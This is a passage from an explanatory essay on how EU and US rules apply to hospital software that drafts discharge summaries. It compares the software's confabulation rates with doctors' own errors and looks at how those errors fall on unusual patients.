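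The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires providers to enable a system's human overseers to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias and override its output, but it sets no minimum share of errors that they must catch. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between a system's providers and the organisations that use it. Awareness of the bias may also do little good by itself, as the trial with doctors trained in AI in Pakistan suggests.

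After release, providers must collect and analyse data on how their systems perform. The European Commission's text of *Article 72* requires them to have a written monitoring plan and gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for it. This is the Act's clearest requirement for evidence from actual use, but it leaves the size of any audit to the plan.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator, gives two new dates:

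- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment and credit assessment.
- 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product laws listed in Annex I, which include those on medical devices.

The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) attributes part of the compliance burden to delays in preparing technical standards. Such standards might eventually define "appropriate" more precisely.

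The hospital's software might not fall under these rules. According to the same preamble, an AI system doesn't perform a safety function if its only purpose is something like user assistance, service efficiency or convenience, and a supplier could describe a tool for drafting summaries that way. The software could still be high-risk if it counts as a medical device in its own right, so whether the rules apply may depend on what the supplier claims the software is for.

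In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates this kind of software only if it is a medical device. A 2016 law exempts some software that advises health professionals if, among other conditions, they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Generative AI that counts as a device falls under the same general law as other devices. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA asks manufacturers of AI devices to explain how they validated the devices and how they will manage performance after release. Under guidance from December 2024, the FDA can authorise in advance a manufacturer's specific plan for later changes. Neither document sets a maximum rate of confabulation.

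In its voluntary 2024 guidance on generative AI, NIST suggests that organisations check the sources and citations in a system's output before release and during later monitoring. It also warns against judging a system's abilities from narrow or anecdotal tests. NIST suggests that organisations set minimum performance thresholds for approving a release, but lets them choose the values.

### When doctors make mistakes too

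Since regulators give no number, the obvious standard is how many bad summaries the hospital would produce without the software. Suppose its doctors put a serious false statement into 200 summaries a year when they write all of them. Even the pessimistic estimate of 124 with the software would be an improvement, though it leaves out the few errors doctors make in summaries they write after the detector withholds a draft. A hospital that rejected the software because it sometimes invents things would therefore have about 76 more bad summaries a year.

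The argument for using such a tool is stronger where medical care is scarce. Agweyu and colleagues note that sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the rich countries of the OECD. Many patients there will never get a second opinion from a specialist, so a tool that is often helpful and sometimes wrong might still be worth having. Okumu accepts this promise but asks whether people are honest about how much progress is still needed.

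One objection is that the human error rate is often a guess. The hospital would have to grade its doctors' summaries as strictly as the software's, which it could do during the silent run. Mukundan and colleagues cite a study of hospital inpatients in which GPT-4 Turbo's summaries were more concise and coherent than the physicians' but were less comprehensive and contained more errors. That model is old, but the study is a good reason to measure doctors' errors before assuming that they make more.

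A stronger objection is that a lower total can hide harm to particular patients. If the safeguards catch the same share of errors in both groups, about 120 of the 124 remaining bad summaries will belong to unusual patients. If the doctors' 200 errors are spread evenly, only 20 belong to these patients. Even if doctors are three times as likely to make a mistake with an unusual patient, that number rises only to 50. The software would therefore reduce errors overall while greatly increasing them for the people with the most complicated illnesses, and it is hard to see why they should accept that.

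Mukundan and colleagues argue that the comparison should cover every practicable option and how each distributes its errors. The hospital could restore the restriction it gave up and have doctors write the summaries for unusual patients. Suppose its rule recognises 80% of these patients and the safeguards still let through 24% of bad drafts. About 28 of the software's errors would reach family doctors, along with 16 to 40 errors that hospital doctors make in summaries for the patients the rule excludes. The total of 44 to 68 is lower than both 124 and 200, and within the hospital's limit. The 2,000 unusual patients whom the rule misses would still be worse off than if a doctor had written their summaries, so the hospital should look for them in its audits and improve the rule as it finds them.
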